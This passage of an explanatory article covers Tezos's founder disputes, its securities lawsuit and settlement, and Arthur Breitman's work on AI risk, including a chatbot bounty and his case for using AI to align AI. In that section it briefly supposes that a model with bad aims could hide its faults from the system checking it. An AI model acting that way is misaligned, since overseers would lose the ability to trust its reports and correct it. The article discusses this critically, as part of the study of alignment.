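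After leaving the council, Schmitz-Krummacher blamed the Breitmans for being late in writing the code and setting up the infrastructure for the launch, as VentureBeat reported in *Former Tezos board member says founders have caused a catastrophe*. Later events partly support him. When Kathleen Breitman spoke in Los Angeles, she expected to release the tokens "in the next few weeks". Gevers left within days and a friendly council took over, yet the first release took another four months. The new council had to make up for lost hiring, so Gevers may still be responsible for part of that delay. But he cannot have been the only cause, though the founders' public statements that autumn implied he was.

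### Donation or security

American courts use the Howey test, named after a 1946 Supreme Court case, to decide whether a deal is an investment contract and therefore a security. A deal qualifies if people put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from the efforts of others. Courts give more weight to the economic reality of the deal than to the label the parties chose.

The evidence that the contributions were investments is stronger than the evidence that they were donations. Contributors would get tokens in proportion to what they gave, the Breitmans had written of "initial investment[s]" in forum posts, and early buyers had received a discount, which makes little sense for a donation. Whether the tokens became worth anything depended on work that DLS and the foundation had yet to do. On the other side, the foundation had promised no financial return and no refund, and some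 people surely gave because they wanted the software to exist. On July 25, less than two weeks after the Tezos sale closed, the SEC published a report that applied the Howey test to the tokens of the DAO, the drained Ethereum fund, and concluded that they were securities.

Seeborg's order of August 7, 2018, on the defendants' motions to dismiss was the closest a court came to the question. The foundation argued that the case belonged in Zug and that any sale had happened on Alderney. Seeborg held that, on Anvari's account, a reasonable user would not have realised that the contribution terms applied. He warned that this might prove a "fleeting procedural mercy", since Anvari had avoided saying whether he knew of the terms. Seeborg also found that the facts supported an inference that the sale took place in the United States. Anvari had taken part from there, through a website that was hosted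 in Arizona and that Breitman mainly ran from California. The marketing was aimed almost entirely at Americans, and more of the computers that confirmed Anvari's ether transfer were in the United States than in any other country.

The Breitmans and DLS argued that only the foundation had sold anything, and compared themselves to the accountants and lawyers who assist in a sale. Seeborg was unconvinced, because they had created the technology, set up the foundation and supervised the sale minute by minute. He kept them and the foundation in the case. He dismissed the claims against Bitcoin Suisse for good. He also dismissed the claims against Draper, because Anvari hadn't claimed to have heard of Draper before contributing, but he allowed Anvari to try again.

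Seeborg's ruling only allowed the case to continue, and did not hold that tez was a security. He was assuming the plaintiff's facts to be true, and none of the defendants' arguments at that stage depended on whether tez was a security. Skadden's *Northern District of California Denies Cryptocurrency Foundation's Motion to Dismiss* (2018), a law firm's summary, incorrectly reports that he held it to be one.

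The case never reached trial. The foundation's lawyers got some of the other suits dismissed and took the remaining plaintiffs to mediation before a retired federal judge, according to Davis Polk's *First-of-its-kind settlement for Tezos in cryptocurrency securities action*. The parties proposed a $25 million settlement in March 2020, and Seeborg gave it final approval on August 28. Irrera and Stecklow (2020) reported that the foundation paid the whole sum and then had $635 million in assets, so the settlement cost it about 4 percent of its assets. The plaintiffs' lawyers took more than $8.5 million, leaving about $16.5 million for contributors who had lost money, according to The Block's *Tezos Foundation reaches $25 million settlement with investors in ICO lawsuit* (2020). The Breitmans paid nothing, so the compensation in effect came from money that contributors had given the foundation.

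In March 2026, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). The release lists tez among the tokens that are digital commodities rather than securities, as Lewis Beischer of the consulting firm AlixPartners notes. That classification covers the token as it is now. Jenner & Block's *SEC and CFTC Issue Landmark Joint Interpretation on Crypto Asset Classification* notes that, under the same release, a commodity can still be sold in a deal that counts as an investment contract. The status of the 2017 sale is therefore still open, though contributors have already settled their claims and a ruling now looks very unlikely.

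### Breitman's later roles

After the dispute ended, the foundation began to spend, and by September 2018 it had given more than $30 million in grants to people building tools and services for Tezos, according to *Tezos Co-founder Kathleen Breitman Turns Focus to Video Games* (Roberts, 2018). Its purchase of DLS moved more slowly. In August 2019, Kathleen Breitman signed a binding pledge to give 15 percent of her share of the proceeds to charity, and CoinDesk's *Tezos Co-Creator Commits to Donating Millions in Future XTZ Proceeds* (2019) described those proceeds as still to come.

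Arthur Breitman joined the foundation's council in February 2021, three years after Gevers left. The foundation was originally meant to keep the founders at a distance from the public's money, and his seat on the council brings him closer to it. He is also a director of Trilitech. His speaker biography from SALT, a conference organiser, calls Trilitech an "adoption team", but it also helps write the upgrades.

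## Breitman's investment in alignment research and his posts on AI risk

Conjecture (2022), a new London company for alignment research, named Breitman among its backers when it announced its launch on April 8. The company raised roughly $10 million that year. The announcement gives no sums, so how much of that came from Breitman is unknown.

### What Conjecture set out to do

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Most of its early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had built and released open language models. The founders expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people across most intellectual work, to arrive soon and to come from existing machine-learning methods. They planned to train and study advanced models without making the most powerful ones more powerful.

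One research project treated language models as simulators. On this view, a model like GPT imitates whatever writer or character the text so far suggests, and has no goal of its own. Another was in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Conjecture wanted methods that would still work on models with many billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Examples were finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there, or training one model to label the parts of another. The staff also planned to revisit alignment ideas that the field had dropped too quickly, and to keep results private by default in case publication helped someone build something dangerous.

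Conjecture's founders chose a for-profit company because they thought products and investors would let them grow faster than donations would. In a footnote, the company promised to ask outside researchers about the risks of its products before releasing them.

Breitman may have invested because he was worried about AI. The founders wrote that interest from many investors would let them choose ones who supported the mission, "like our current investors". The terms were also poor for someone who cared only about profit, because the founders kept complete control of the company and no investor could force it to put revenue ahead of safety.

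The investment may also have been a commercial bet. Conjecture intended to sell products, and its team knew how to train large language models more than half a year before ChatGPT made that skill far more valuable. Several other backers were experienced technology investors, including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The launch announcement's praise for its investors is also weak evidence of what they wanted.

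Both motives could have played a part. Breitman does not seem to have explained the investment in public, but what he wrote a year later makes it likely that concern about AI was at least one reason.

### A $5,000 chatbot

In early 2023 a user called ArthurB offered $5,000 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment, for a chatbot that could answer newcomers' objections to the idea of AI risk. ArthurB is very likely Breitman, who uses the same name on X, formerly Twitter. One team of contestants said they had sent ArthurB their entry by Twitter message, and others in the discussion called him Arthur, though nobody gave a surname.

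ArthurB's post *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* compares the weak arguments that people kept repeating when they had just heard of existential risk from AI to squares on a bingo card. He wanted to help people get past these arguments faster. He thought a long list of questions and answers would help, but a patient chatbot would be better.

His design would now be called retrieval-augmented generation. A program splits LessWrong posts, papers and books into passages and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, a language model writes search queries, the program finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to those of the queries, and the model composes an answer from them without needing to be retrained. ArthurB expected that such a chatbot's bad answers would usually be irrelevant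 rather than contrary to the views in the sources. That was a little optimistic, because a model can misread a passage or add something the passage doesn't contain.

He also thought builders might have to get around ChatGPT's training, which he believed made it play down the danger. One reader said a carefully edited set of answers would still be more useful than a fairly good chatbot. After GPT-4 came out that March, another reader found that pasting a long essay on AI risk into the model's instructions was almost enough.

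ArthurB gave the prize to a user called laserfiche, whose entry he described as the best and only submission. Yet at least three other teams had posted links to their chatbots in the same discussion, and he didn't explain why they hadn't counted. One of the chatbots was AlignmentSearch. Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee wrote in *Introducing AlignmentSearch* that they had built it in response to the bounty. They later directed users to the chatbot of Stampy, a volunteer project that answers questions about AI safety. Stampy's developers had also entered an early prototype, and *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023), a set of slides from April 13, quotes the bounty in describing the project. The $5,000 prize therefore produced several prototypes and brought some attention to a project that already existed. It is unknown whether the chatbots changed anyone's mind.

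### The argument for buying time

ArthurB was answering people who thought that only a technical solution to alignment mattered, because educating the public would achieve little and coordination between developers was too hard. He granted that this view had some merit, but argued that education could make the leading developers slightly more careful, influence company culture, widen the range of policies that people would consider, and "buy a bit of time". He added that his readers had probably not come up with these ideas alone, so anyone who dismissed outreach was also dismissing their own ability to do anything.

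That last point shows only that outreach can persuade the sort of person who reads LessWrong, not that it can change what a company does when slowing down would cost it money and let a rival get ahead.

In another LessWrong comment he explained why persuading even one company might matter. AI researchers had overlooked simple but important ideas for decades, such as good ways to set a network's starting values before training, so a single group might take a very long time to reach AGI. Because only a few groups were in the lead, he thought slowing one of them could delay the first AGI by years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, had suggested six months. ArthurB accepted that the extra time would be of little use unless people spent it on alignment research.

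A simple model shows how much depends on the number of groups. Suppose there are n groups working independently, each with the same chance of success every month, and that a group working alone would take T years on average. The first success then comes after T/n years on average. If one group stops altogether, the added delay is:

T/(n − 1) − T/n = T/(n(n − 1))

If T is 12 years and there are three groups, the expected wait rises from four years to six. With ten groups it rises by only about seven weeks.

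The weak point is the assumption that the groups are independent. AI companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so an idea that one of them finds soon reaches the rest. The argument also assumes that progress depends on rare insights. The founders of Conjecture, which Breitman backed, generally accepted the scaling hypothesis, which holds that larger models trained with more data and computing power will keep becoming more capable. If they were right, a rival with enough money and chips could soon do what the group that stopped would have done, and the delay would be much shorter.

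The bounty post's answer to anyone worried about making things worse was "you're overthinking this". One reader called this attitude unreasonable, both in general and in this case. ArthurB agreed in general but not about the chatbot. He replied that many people on the forum were too afraid to act, "especially given that the default isn't looking great". He added that the consequences of a chatbot would be small and that its builders could learn from the results. He gave "let's make AI Open!", presumably a dig at OpenAI, as an example of a foolish thing people do to feel they are doing something. His reply is convincing for a weekend project, where mistakes do little harm, but it doesn't justify larger interventions, as his own example suggests.

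### Using AI to align AI

ArthurB also defended using AI systems to help align other AI systems. Critics compare this to calling in one Godzilla to fight another, which would be bad for Tokyo whichever won. He replied that the comparison relied too much on intuition, and that the effect on Tokyo was a poor guide when the second monster was coming anyway. The critics had also mocked the idea of fixing hardware faults in software. He pointed out that quantum computers are supposed to work that way, with software correcting the hardware's frequent errors.

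The analogy with quantum computers supports him only up to a point. Error correction works when faults are mostly independent, so the sound parts can correct the faulty ones, but AI models trained in similar ways may share a flaw. A model with bad aims might also hide its faults from the system checking it, which faulty hardware doesn't do. Using AI could still be the best option, particularly if powerful systems are coming whatever alignment researchers do, but the analogy doesn't show that it is safe.

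### People who accept human extinction

On July 21, 2025, Breitman began a social media thread by describing people who had accepted "a gradual extinction of biological humans". Some prominent people in AI hold similar views. An article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls this a niche position with influential believers. Google co-founder Larry Page argued that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and that the best minds should win. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, compared AI systems to children and asked why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter.

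The comparison with children is the best argument on this side. Parents expect their children to outlive them and make their own choices, and most would not want to control them forever. If what matters is that there are minds leading good lives, it is hard to say why those minds must be biological.

But children share most of their parents' nature and usually grow up among people who care about them. An AI system may share none of that, and alignment researchers are trying to settle, among other things, whether its aims will be worthwhile. Being smarter doesn't give a system good aims. Comparing AI systems to children also doesn't justify the death of people who are alive now and have not agreed to be replaced.

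Breitman, commenting on LessWrong as ArthurB, ridiculed the view, which he said was popular with Silicon Valley investors, that the goal should be to create entropy as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, a movement in favour of developing AI quickly, draws on similar ideas from physics. Its supporters don't all accept human extinction, so the comment is only indirect evidence of his view of Page's and Sutton's position.

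### Two forecasts

At EthCC, an Ethereum conference held in Brussels in July 2024, Breitman predicted that AI would do "a lot of" the world's future software development. Akhtar also reported in *Tezos Co-Founder on Mumbai Upgrade, Jstz and Artificial Intelligence* that Breitman thought AI writes best in languages with plenty of existing code to learn from. Breitman said it would do well in JavaScript or Python and less well in COBOL, an old business language.

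The main forecast has come true. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and could often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But the forecast was not especially daring, because many programmers were already using AI assistants in 2024 and "a lot" is an easy standard to meet.

He also had an interest in making this point about languages, because it supported Jstz, a system Tezos developers were building to run JavaScript programs on a Tezos rollup. The point also counts against Michelson, Tezos's own contract language, because an AI has far less Michelson code to learn from. Michelson's checks may partly make up for this by giving an AI precise error messages to work from.

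In his other forecast, made on July 19, 2025, he was 80 percent confident that an AI's gold-medal run at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, had cost more than $1 million in computing. He must have meant OpenAI's model, because OpenAI announced its result that day and Google DeepMind didn't announce its own until July 21. Neither company gave a cost in its announcement, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

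A rough calculation suggests that the figure was too high if he meant only the exam itself. OpenAI said its model worked under the same time limits as the students, two sessions of four and a half hours. At about $2.50 an hour to rent a leading AI chip, $1 million pays for 400,000 chip-hours. Using those in nine hours would take about 44,000 chips running at once. OpenAI had enough chips to do that, but it would have been an extraordinary amount for six problems. If he was also counting the cost of training the model, $1 million is easy to believe.

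### How he came to the subject

Breitman does not appear to have published an account of what drew him to AI risk. In the bounty post, ArthurB explained why he wanted to educate other people, but not how he came to the subject himself. ArthurB has also commented on self-driving cars, which Breitman once worked on, but only to argue that they should be as safe as a rested, attentive driver. He thought the average driver was too low a standard because the average includes people who are drunk or texting.

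In his LessWrong comments, he also defended evidential decision theory, which holds that a rational agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. In a standard objection, a gene causes both cancer and a taste for chewing gum. Chewing is harmless, but it is a sign of the gene, so the theory seems to recommend giving up gum for no benefit. ArthurB answered that the gene could lead someone to chew only by making them like gum. People already know whether they like it, so chewing gives them no new evidence about their risk. Philosophers call this the tickle defence. He may have encountered both decision theory and AI risk on LessWrong, where they were regular topics, but he hasn't said so.
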